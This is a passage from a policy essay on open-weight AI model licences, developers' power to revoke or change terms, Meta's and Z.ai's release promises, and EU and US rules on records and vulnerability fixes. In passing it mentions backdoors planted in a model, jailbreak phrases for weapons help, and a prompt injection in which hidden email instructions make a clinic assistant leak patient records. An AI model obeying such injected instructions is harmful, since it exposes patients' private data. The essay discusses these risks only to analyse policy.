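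A developer that learns of a breach can contact the user, ask a hosting site to remove the copy, or sue. The RAIL Initiative recommends talking to the user first and treats court as the exception. A takedown request is most useful when someone has published a derived model without the required restrictions, because the host can check whether the terms are missing.

### The Stable Diffusion 3 dispute

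Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024 under two licences, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium now available as open source* (2024). The free licence covered only non-commercial research. The other cost at least $20 a month and was open to independent creators and companies with annual revenue below $1 million. Stability AI could end the free licence if a user broke its terms, and the user then had to delete the model.

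Civitai, the model-sharing site, soon suspended everything based on Stable Diffusion 3. Landian News' *Civitai Halts All Stable Diffusion 3 Model Releases Amid Copyright Concerns* reports that the suspension covered fine-tuned versions and models trained on images Stable Diffusion 3 had generated. Civitai feared that Stability AI was claiming rights over both. Stability AI was short of money, and Landian News' *Stability AI Announces New License Agreement* reports that Civitai worried about what a new owner of the company might do with those claims.

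A large host stopped distributing the model because Stability AI or a buyer might end users' licences, although Stability AI had not ended any. Stability AI therefore lost users because it had kept too much power. KDE had dealt with the same worry about Qt by getting each new owner to sign its agreement, but Stability AI's users had no organisation negotiating for them.

On 5 July, Stability AI replaced the licences, admitting in its *License Update* that the commercial licence had "caused some confusion and concern". Landian News reported that the new Community License made commercial use free for anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue. Stability AI kept its right to end the licence for a breach and require deletion. The version listed under Stability AI (2024) also links to a separate use policy.

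In July 2025, Stability AI changed the linked use policy for models it had already released, and Civitai announced that it would no longer allow new sexually explicit images made with them. The change covered Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and several video and audio models, though people could still download these models from Civitai. It did not affect the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, because their licences print the prohibited uses in full instead of linking to a page that Stability AI could edit.

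The episode is good evidence that a developer can use a linked policy to narrow what people do with a model they already have, at least on a public website. It does not show whether Stability AI could have enforced the new policy in court against an existing user. Somebody making pictures at home could also ignore the policy without Stability AI finding out.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* gives the developer even more power. It calls the permission "revocable" and lets the company end it "at any time upon notice", after which the user must stop using the model and anything derived from it. Black Forest Labs cannot change the terms without the user's signature, but it could tell the user to sign new ones or lose the old licence.

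| Licence | Can the developer change the terms for an existing copy? | What can the developer do about a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | No, but users must make reasonable efforts to update | Ask a host to remove a copy, or sue |
| Gemma terms from April 2024 | Google reserves the right to change the linked policy | End the licence and require deletion, including derived models |
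| Llama 3.2 | Unclear for the linked policy | End the licence and require deletion |
| Stability AI Community License | Stability AI changed the linked policy in 2025 | End the licence and require deletion |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | Only with the user's signature | The licence ends automatically, and Black Forest Labs can also end it without a breach |

### Google and Meta adopt Apache 2.0

Google gave up these powers over its newest open models in 2026. On 2 April, it announced in *Gemma 4* (2026) that the family, with models of up to 31 billion parameters, would use the Apache 2.0 licence. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google wanted them to be able to build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Rivals such as Mistral and Alibaba already offered models under open-source licences, so Google had probably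 lost some users because of its restrictions.

Meta followed in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Willison (2026) welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". The old terms still apply to earlier Gemma and Llama models.

The Apache 2.0 licence gives users of Gemma 4 an irrevocable permission. If Gemma 4 turns out to recommend dangerous drug doses, Google can publish a corrected version but cannot use the licence to make a clinic install it.

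### The proposal for modifiable licences

Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, argue that developers should be able to change or revoke a model's licence after release. A developer would use a modifiable version of a familiar licence, marked by an "M" before its name, such as M-Apache 2.0. The developer could then require all users to install a newer version, accept additional restrictions or stop using the model.

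They argue that developers cannot predict every harmful use on release day and that tests before release cover only a narrow range of uses. People find ways around safeguards, and a developer may discover months later that an employee planted hidden behaviour in the model or that the company collected its training data unlawfully. A developer that can't withdraw a dangerous model may also remain exposed to legal claims. Licences usually disclaim liability, but many courts will not enforce a disclaimer for gross negligence, and Quebec does not allow one for bodily injury. Some developers might release models they would otherwise keep private if they knew they could withdraw them later.

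In one example from the proposal, a developer releases a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent accidents at work. The developer later learns that somebody is using it for mass surveillance, to identify people by their walk. Under a modifiable licence, the developer could prohibit that use for everyone. If the developer found hidden behaviour in the model, it could consider ending the licence. Users would have 30 days to comply in either case.

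The proposal limits these powers by requiring the developer to act in good faith and treat all users in the same position alike. The developer must not use them to start charging for a free model or to exclude a competitor. Users should get enough time to make the change, and anyone who distributes the model must pass the notice on.

The draft licence text is weaker than the article that explains it. The text requires good faith and lists three permitted reasons, but it sets no minimum time for users to comply. It also does not require the new version to come under the original licence, so a developer might try what MongoDB did with its security patches. One permitted reason is to "prevent liability to the licensor", so if a novelist threatened to sue over the training data, the developer could tell every user to stop, even though the model was working safely.

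### The same power can withdraw access

A licence clause that lets a developer compel safety fixes also lets it withdraw access. If a clinic's model recommends dangerous doses, the developer could use the clause to make the clinic replace the model, but it could also use the clause to shut down the clinic's product. A good-faith requirement helps, but the developer decides first and the clinic has to go to court to challenge the decision. A company that bought the developer could inherit this power and interpret good faith less generously.

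Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users would avoid these licences, but argue that losing a model is manageable because businesses increasingly build products that can switch between models. They also acknowledge that replacing a model requires substantial testing and fine-tuning. For a hospital, this difficulty is more convincing than the claim that the loss is manageable. They quote the Free Software Foundation's position that software is not free if its developer can revoke the licence of a user who has done nothing wrong.

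Forced updates can make a carefully tested system less safe. Suppose the hospital needs six weeks and $50,000 to repeat its fine-tuning on each new version and test the result. Four compulsory updates a year would cost it $200,000. If it had 30 days to comply with each one, it would also have to choose between switching off the system for twelve days and running a version it had not finished testing. That version might fix the reported fault but introduce another that affects only the hospital's patients.

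The developer would also have trouble enforcing its orders. Gagnon and colleagues concede that the systems behind GitHub and Hugging Face have no "kill switch". Each copy is independent, and a notice may have to pass through several projects, some of which nobody maintains any more. They suggest that users could sign up for a newsletter or hosting sites could send notices automatically. They recognise that compulsory registration would look like gatekeeping and oblige the developer to look after users' email addresses.

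They mention WizardLM-2 as a model that Microsoft could not take back. Under a modifiable licence, Microsoft could have ordered OctoAI to stop running it and asked Hugging Face to remove the copies. Both were companies with reputations and lawyers, so they might well have complied, but an anonymous user with a saved copy could have ignored the order. Mitchell wonders whether people underestimate how much easier revocation becomes when most users get their software from a few central sites. Central sites may make it easier to stop new downloads, but they do not help with the copies people already have.

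The lawyer writing for SonarSource expected the OpenRAIL ban on medical advice to have some effect, because hospitals employ people to check such rules, but expected the ban on harassment to have almost none. By the same reasoning, compulsory updates would probably work better against accidents than against misuse, because a hospital that unknowingly runs a faulty model has good reason to respond to a warning, while a person who wants the fault will keep the old version. If copyright does not protect weights, the developer might also have no claim against someone who got the file without agreeing to the licence.

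### A duty limited to critical faults

A licence could return to BigScience's original purpose and require users to act only on critical faults. The developer would have to publish a description of the fault and a test that reproduces it, and an independent tester would have to confirm that the fault could cause serious injury. Users would then have 90 days to install the developer's fix, use another fix that passes the test, or switch off the affected function. The fix would come under the original licence, which would otherwise stay irrevocable.

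Under these terms, the clinic could keep its fine-tuned model and add a filter that blocks all dosing advice. If a critical fault appeared every two years and the clinic always chose to test a new version for $50,000, the duty would cost it $25,000 a year on average. The developer could not use the clause to impose an ordinary upgrade or end the licence for everyone.

Publishing the test is a bad idea for some faults. If a particular phrase gets the model to explain how to make a weapon, anyone could read that phrase in a public test. The developer could instead give the test only to the independent tester and registered users, though other users would then be less able to check their own fixes.

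A developer that mainly fears a mistake on release day could reserve the right to withdraw a model within 30 days of release and make the licence irrevocable after that. This clause would have allowed the withdrawal of WizardLM-2 and the larger VibeVoice model, but not of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway deleted much later. Companies that wanted certainty could wait a month before spending money on the model.

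These narrower designs would not let a developer ban a harmful use that it discovered a year after release, such as surveillance of how people walk. Legislators and regulators would have to deal with such uses. The developer also could not easily see whether a clinic had installed a fix. But a clinic that ignored a published warning would be in a difficult position if the model then injured a patient. Gagnon and colleagues make a similar point about a company that keeps distributing software with a security flaw it knows about. A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 can publish such a warning too, without keeping any power to end the licence.

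## Meta and Z.ai: promises about the next model and its evaluations

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 and promised to publish the weights of its much larger Muse Spark 1.2. Nobody outside Meta had the Spark weights, so users would have no copy to use if the company changed its plans, as it had already done once that year.

### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open-source AI "represents the world's best shot at harnessing this technology", as quoted in Intelligibberish's *Meta Spent Years Championing Open-Source AI. Muse Spark Kills That Story*. Meanwhile, research projects and start-ups built on Llama. But a general argument for openness doesn't commit a company to releasing a particular model by a particular date, so nobody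 can identify when the company has broken a commitment.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model in a year, and kept the weights closed. Only invited partners could use the API. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's Superintelligence Labs, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions", according to crypto.news. On 5 August Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, also closed, without mentioning open source, but five days later it promised to open the model's weights.

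In *Meta Reopens Its Models*, the industry analyst Patience (2026) thought the wording of two statements from Meta left the company room to hold things back. Wang had promised "an open weight version of Muse Spark 1.2", which might not be the same model as Muse Spark 1.2, and Zuckerberg had written that Meta would resume releasing some open-source models. Meta expected to publish the weights within weeks but gave no date.

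Meta released the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October, 66 days after the promise. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, the company had trained the model further to resist misuse when it runs without a hosted model's filters. Some observers suspected that this training had damaged the model. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thought it more likely that the model was a safety-tuned Muse Spark 1.2 that had lost one point on an independent index of model ability.

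Meta broadly kept its promise, and it had a good reason to change the model before releasing the weights. But a company that had tested Muse Spark 1.2 through the API while waiting for them would have had to repeat its tests on the downloadable version.

### The Muse Model License

Patience noted that Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence dropped Llama's use policy and limits on large companies. Muse Spark Open brought both back in a different form. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free."

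Lambert, who writes about open models, found that the licence contains nearly every restriction developers have tried in recent years. Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". A company whose total revenue exceeds $20 million a month needs a separate licence to deploy the model. Users must accept a use policy, and the terms also cover derived models and the model's outputs. Companies may use the model for internal research and applications.

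Suppose a hospital group with revenue of $30 million a month fine-tunes the model to answer patients' questions in a free app. By Lambert's description of the licence, the group would need a separate licence from Meta even though the app earns nothing. It could use the same model to summarise referral letters for its own doctors without a separate licence.

Hosting companies face the same limit. Meta named seven that offered the model on the first day, including Together AI and Fireworks AI. A host with revenue of $18 million a month would no longer qualify for the free terms if its revenue grew by a little over 11%. If it could not then agree on a separate licence with Meta, its customers would have to move.

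The terms on outputs are harder to apply. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether they can safely do this with Muse Spark Open. Zuckerberg's letter of 10 August had defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and Meta had trained Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's outputs.

Mixpeek, a software company, describes the download on Hugging Face as gated. Gated downloads there require people to log in and share their contact details with the developer. Meta therefore has a list of people it could notify about a fault or a breach, and better evidence that they agreed to a contract. It has neither for people who get the weights from someone else.

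Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Even if that is right, a hospital building a record system to last ten years cannot rely on Meta not noticing it. Before investing in a product, a company should check whether Meta can end the Muse licence and require deletion after a breach, as it can with Llama 3.2. It should also check whether Meta can end the licence without a breach, and whether changes to the use policy apply to existing copies.

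### The board's power over releases

Zuckerberg's August letter also gave Meta's independent directors authority to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether the company follows them. Patience called this a meaningful concession from a founder-controlled company. He thought Meta had designed it to reassure businesses that openness would depend on an institutional process rather than one executive's preference.

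The directors' authority could make Meta's safety promises more credible, but it seems too narrow to do the same for its promises of future weights. If the directors approve a rule that Meta must not release a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, they can object when management tries to release one. But Meta can still withhold the weights of a model that passes every test, because criteria for a safe release do not require the company to release anything.

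The directors probably could not resist Zuckerberg for long, either. His shares carry most of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who refuse him. A board can also usually reverse its own decisions, unless the company's founding documents prevent it. Users have no seat on the board and no contract with it. KDE, by comparison, has the deciding votes on the Qt foundation's board, and the foundation already holds a licence to the code.

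The directors could still make a breach more damaging to Meta by making it public. They could publish the criteria, sign a statement for each release that the model met them, and say publicly if management overruled them. In its October announcement, Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in the company's own safety framework, but it did not mention the directors.

Patience wrote in August that the real test of the new governance would come when Meta had a frontier model to release. By October it had one, Muse Wonder, which it launched a few days before Muse Spark Open. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder, the stronger of the two, proprietary. This doesn't break a promise, because Zuckerberg had only committed Meta to opening some of its models.

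### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai, the international brand of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, made a more precise promise that month. It launched GLM-5.3 on its own servers on 14 August, according to IntuitionLabs, and promised to publish the weights two weeks later.

Z.ai waited because of the model's skill at hacking. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this skill "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai used the two weeks for a safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

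On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The concern was reasonable, although OpenAI sells closed models and so had an interest in raising it. The DeepLearning.AI article contrasts his warning with a test of another open-weight model, Kimi K3, by the US and UK AI safety institutes. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This result is only mildly reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's own tests.

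Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology company noze. Anyone could verify that Z.ai had kept this promise. But a developer that sets a release date before a safety evaluation has finished must break its promise if the results are bad. The model card gives Z.ai's benchmark scores but not the partners' findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release. Z.ai could have promised that by 28 August it would publish either the weights or its reasons for withholding them.

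### The condition on large hosts

Z.ai did not announce the licence at launch. GLM-5.2 had come under the MIT licence, so users might have expected the same again. According to noze, which read the new licence file on 2 September, the text follows MIT almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it meets both of these tests:

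- It sells access to the model, for running or fine-tuning it, in a way that gives customers meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data.
- It and its affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months.

A cloud company of that size would need the review to offer GLM-5.3 through an API. A phone maker with the same revenue could build the model into a photo app without it, because the licence exempts products in which the model only powers particular features. It also exempts companies that only forward requests to someone else's servers.

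The licence files show that this condition applies to GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters, and not to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.ai released at almost the same time. Flash has the ordinary MIT licence, which Z.ai also states in its post *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*.

The licence terms can also depend on where a user downloads the model. Nvidia offers Flash in its software catalogue, and NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash* puts that download under Nvidia's own Open Model Agreement, with the MIT licence listed as additional information. Someone who wants only the MIT terms can get the model from Z.ai's Hugging Face page, and should keep a record of the download.

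Z.ai decides what the security review covers and how to conduct it. A cloud company cannot know in advance what it would have to show, and Z.ai could use the review to delay a host that competes with its own service. Smaller customers would not need a review themselves, but they could lose the option to run the model on their usual cloud provider.

The condition probably does little to stop hackers, who can download the weights or use a smaller host. At most, it could push the largest hosts to monitor their customers more closely, and those hosts already have the most staff to do so.

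A large host that refuses the review could instead train GLM-5.2 further itself, since that model remains available under the MIT license. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 this way, without changing the base model, though it has not disclosed the data it used. The host would start much closer to the new model than users usually do when a developer changes its terms.

### Making a promise of evaluations specific

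When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it published a model card with detailed safety results, and a methodology report linked from its benchmark scores. It promised that a "full evaluation report" would be "available soon". It is unclear whether Meta has since published the full report.

Meta had evaluated the model against its safety framework before deciding to release it, so it already had the results on 15 October. It may have needed time to write them up and remove anything dangerous. But by the time such a report appears, people have fine-tuned the model and put it into products. A developer can avoid this by waiting for the report before publishing the weights, as Z.ai waited for its partners' evaluation.

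If Meta published a ten-page summary in 2028, it could argue that this was the full report and that two years was soon enough. The table compares Meta's promise with one that a user could check.

| | Meta's promise of 15 October 2026 | A promise that a user could check |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A "full evaluation report" | Test questions, grading code, settings and all results, including failures, for each risk |
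| Date | "Soon" | By 15 November 2026, or a public notice giving the reason and a new date |
| Version | Muse Spark Open | The hash of the exact weights tested, with any filters and standing instructions |
| Retention | None stated | At the same address and in a research archive until October 2031, with corrections added and old versions kept |

A report on this model needs to identify the version clearly because the model has more than one name. PyTorch calls it Muse Spark 1.2 in its title and says in the text that it shares a base with Muse Spark 1.3, while Meta calls it Muse Spark Open. A report on "Muse Spark" might describe the model that Meta runs behind its own filters. Meta recommends adding safeguards suited to each use, so a hospital also needs to know whether the published results come from the bare model or from a system that already had safeguards.

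Z.ai's model card shows how much detail a developer can provide on release day. For CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, Z.ai gives the number of tasks (1,507), the number of attempts at each (one), the name and version of the program that ran the model, and the settings. Z.ai also lists two websites the model could reach and says it blocked the rest to prevent cheating. For two other tests, Z.ai describes replacing checks that had wrongly flagged honest solutions.

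Even these notes leave room for doubt. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks within two hours and Kimi K3 solved 36. Z.ai did not use a clock to measure the two hours. It used "the API inference time rescaled by per-model tokens per second rate", with rates of 115 for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. noze took this to mean that both models could write the same number of tokens. But Z.ai may instead have converted each model's output into time at that model's usual speed. Ignoring other delays, the two models could then have written

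115 × 7,200 = 828,000 tokens and 40 × 7,200 = 288,000 tokens.

If so, part of GLM-5.3's lead could have come from having almost three times as much room to work. Anyone with the test code could check this in minutes, which is a good reason to name the code in the promise.

The card's scores measure what GLM-5.3 can do, such as write software and find flaws. None measures how often the model refuses dangerous requests, so people who fine-tune it can't get a baseline from the card for their own safety tests. A developer that promises "evaluations" should state which risks they will cover.

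Customers and journalists could see if the developer missed such a date, and a company buying support from the developer could copy the same four terms into its contract.

### What brought Meta back

No user could have compelled Meta to publish Muse Spark 1.2. Anyone who relied on the promise had an even weaker legal claim than Redis's users, because Meta had set no deadline.

Competition was probably the main reason Meta returned to open weights. Patience reports that Chinese developers took a large share of Hugging Face downloads after Llama 4 was poorly received in 2025. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above every Western one if it weren't for Muse Spark Open and another American model announced that week. He also finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and ability, so Meta could expect a large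 audience even for a model that was not the best.

Zuckerberg's letter also asked Washington to remove restrictions that, he argued, held back American open models. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that the new strategy gave Meta a political argument for government support. That argument would have been weak if Meta had kept its own best-known model closed.

The evidence that reputation mattered is weaker. Osmani, a software engineer who collected developers' reactions to Muse Spark in July, found that many saw the closed release as a loss and hoped Meta would reconsider. But some of the same developers praised the model's low price, and people who complain about a closed model can still pay to use it. Patience interpreted the change of plan, which happened within five days in August, as a response to some outside event. It may also have been a smaller change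 than it looked, because Wang had talked about opening future versions since April.

By October, Meta had little to lose by keeping its promise. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, both closed, so it was no longer giving away its best model. Lambert rated Muse Spark Open below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, whose weights were already public. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so withholding the weights would have protected little revenue. In terms of the condition for a promise to hold, the expected damages for breaking this one were close to zero, but Meta also had little to gain from breaking it.

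Publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.4 could cost Meta much more than publishing those of 1.2 if investors press the company to earn more from selling access to its models. Meta plans to spend at least $130 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, and its free cash flow in the second quarter was 91% lower than a year earlier.

Meta could commit itself while it still has little to lose by being open. Muse Spark 1.2 went from closed launch to open release in 71 days. Meta could promise to publish the weights of every later Muse Spark within 90 days of launch, under a licence named in advance, or else publish the safety result that led it to withhold them. A company choosing between the API and another developer's open weights would then know how long it might have to wait for Meta's weights and what terms it would get.

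## European and US law: duties to keep records and fix vulnerabilities

A law can require patches or test records from a developer that refuses to promise them. Two European Union regulations partly do this, and California and New York have narrower laws for the largest developers. A government can also stop a developer from keeping a promise to its customers, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

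### Documentation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, usually the developer. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, current as of 27 July 2026, the provider must document how it trained and tested the model, along with the test results, and show this to the authorities on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The provider also has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

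Providers of open models need the copyright policy and the summary but are exempt from the documentation duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that they must not monetise the model. Putting it in an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

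The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by arguing that open models are already transparent. That is a weak argument for exempting test records, because nobody can read a developer's test results from the weights. A developer could release a model under Apache 2.0 with a one-page model card, keep its safety tests private and still comply.

A developer that uses a more restrictive licence can lose the exemption from the documentation duties. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because large companies need a separate licence to deploy it.

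The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others. A common estimate of training computing is six operations per parameter per token. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so a model like it would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens:

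6 × 42 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 10²⁵.

The provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies. If the Commission disagrees, the provider must test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a frontier release falls into this category even if its licence is open.

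Companies that fine-tune a model rarely become providers themselves, because the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the computing used to train the original, far more than fine-tuning usually takes. Makers of most derived models therefore have no duty under these rules to record their changes or repeat the safety tests, though separate rules apply if they build a system that the Act classes as high-risk. A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes.

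Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Ten years of records under the Code of Practice

Article 53 does not specify how long a provider must keep old documentation, but signatories of the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promise to keep previous versions of a model's documentation for ten years after putting the model on the market. The Act sets the same period for the EU representative that many foreign providers must appoint.

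Downstream companies can ask signatories for further information and should normally get it within 14 days. But signatories do not promise to publish their full records, and this part of the Code does not cover open models that qualify for the exemption.

The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which have released open weights. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it did not make the ten-year promise. Meta publicly refused to sign, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that do not sign, but they must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

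### Support periods under the Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Act is mostly about records and risk. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, requires companies to fix vulnerabilities in hardware and software that they supply in the EU as part of their business, even free of charge.

The manufacturer must deal with security vulnerabilities for as long as people can be expected to use the product. This support period must last at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. The manufacturer must tell buyers the month and year it ends, and must keep each security update available for ten years or until support ends, whichever is later. A company that starts selling a product in January 2028 will normally have to fix vulnerabilities until at least January 2033, and keep a patch from December 2032 available until December 2042.

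The manufacturer must also keep its technical documentation available to the authorities for at least ten years. If it is about to close and can no longer comply, it must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. It does not have to arrange for another party to take over the repairs.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to alert a national cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must provide more details within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users, and the national team can do so if the manufacturer is too slow.

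Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives 11 September 2026 as the start of these reporting duties and 11 December 2027 as the start of most others. The reporting duties cover products already on the market, according to Jones Day (2026), another law firm. ENISA's reporting platform opened the day these duties began, but cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, found that the platform does not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. A company must therefore keep its own records to prove it met the 24-hour deadline.

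The support duties generally do not apply to products on the market before 11 December 2027 unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. Most open-weight models in use today will therefore have no legally required support period.

### Whether downloadable weights are a product

It is unclear whether the CRA covers weights alone. The law firm BCLP quotes the CRA's definition of software as the part of an information system "which consists of computer code", and takes this to mean code that gives a computer instructions. Weights are numbers that other code reads, so they fit this description poorly. A download that combines weights with a program to run them is much more likely to count as software.

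The Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 also considers where software runs. Addleshaw Goddard explains that software is a product if users obtain it and run it on their own systems, but not if they only access it remotely. A packaged model that a hospital downloads could therefore be a product even though the same model, used through the developer's website, is not.

The developer also has to be acting commercially. The CRA does not treat open-source software as commercial if its manufacturer earns no money from it, even if it is uploaded to a public repository. But charging more than cost for technical support, or using free software to sell other services, can make the supply commercial. A developer that sells support contracts to pay for patches might therefore become legally responsible for patching the free version too. That would help users who don't pay, but it might discourage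 a small developer from offering support.

Even if the CRA covers a model, it applies only to faults that a cyber threat can exploit. A clinic's AI assistant has such a vulnerability if hidden instructions in an email can make it send patient records to a stranger. If it recommends a dangerous dose in response to a doctor's ordinary question, that fault may be more harmful, but it is not a cybersecurity vulnerability. The CRA also excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device rules, which have their own safety requirements.

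Manufacturers can limit their repairs to the latest version if existing users can move to it free of charge and without extra costs for adjusting their "hardware and software environment". That wording does not clearly cover the $50,000 a hospital might have to spend repeating its fine-tuning.

### Stewards and companies that sell products

A foundation that supports open-source software for commercial use may count as a steward under the CRA. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it helps to develop the software, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. It has no five-year support duty and does not face fines under the CRA. A foundation that held a model's repository, as CNCF holds the one for NATS, might have these duties, but nobody could use them to make it write a patch.

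A company that sells a product containing an open model has much heavier duties. The law firm CMS writes that it makes little legal difference whether such a company uses an open-source model or a commercial API. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires the company to fix vulnerabilities in the whole product, including components made by others. If the company finds a vulnerability in an open component, it must also tell the maintainers and share any fix it has developed.

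If a company starts selling a hospital booking app that contains a free model in January 2028, and the model's developer closes a year later, the CRA still requires the company to deal with vulnerabilities in the app until at least January 2033. The company could replace the model, add a filter or pay someone to repair the weights. Because it owes customers repairs that the model's developer never promised, it has a good reason to check who maintains a model before choosing it. A business that substantially modifies another's product and puts it on the market also takes on a manufacturer's duties, at least for the part it changed.

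National authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the most important duties. Injured people may also have a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The CRA notes that a manufacturer could be liable for damage caused by a lack of security updates. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

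### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply when the developer of such a model has annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new model, including as a download, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments.

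Developers can remove trade secrets and dangerous details from these documents, but must keep the full versions for five years. They do not have to publish test sets or code, so someone who fine-tunes the model still cannot repeat the tests.

SB 53 also requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer commits to fixing serious safeguard failures in its open models within 60 days and fails to do so, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so the bad publicity would probably matter more. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so openly withdrawing a promise carries less risk than secretly breaking it.

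New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which had a stronger rule on test records, in June 2025. The rule would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced most of its text with wording close to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

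Replacing the original rule was a loss for downstream users, even though it did not require developers to publish everything. Five years of repeatable test records would have let a regulator check old safety claims after a model's faults became apparent. Neither state's law applies these duties to a small developer with a popular model.

### Broken promises as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies of any size. The FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices. The agency's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines these as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone. It also does not need a contract, so it could act on a blog post like Redis's even though readers gave nothing in return.

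The FTC has used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course *Hooked on Phonics*, had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent. It then rented the information to marketers and later rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy to information the company already had was unfair. In 2004 the company settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information.

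A promise of patches is harder to treat as deception, because the developer may have meant it and run out of money later. The case would be stronger if the developer had laid off its engineers but still advertised five years of fixes, or if the promise had a date, unlike Meta's promise of an evaluation report "soon". In 2024 FTC staff examined 184 internet-connected products and found that, for nearly 89% of them, the manufacturers' websites did not disclose how long updates would last. The staff warned that failing to provide updates could be deceptive if a company had made claims about how long a product would remain usable.

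Users cannot sue under the FTC Act. The FTC usually cannot impose a penalty for a first deceptive claim, but it can order a company to change its conduct and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

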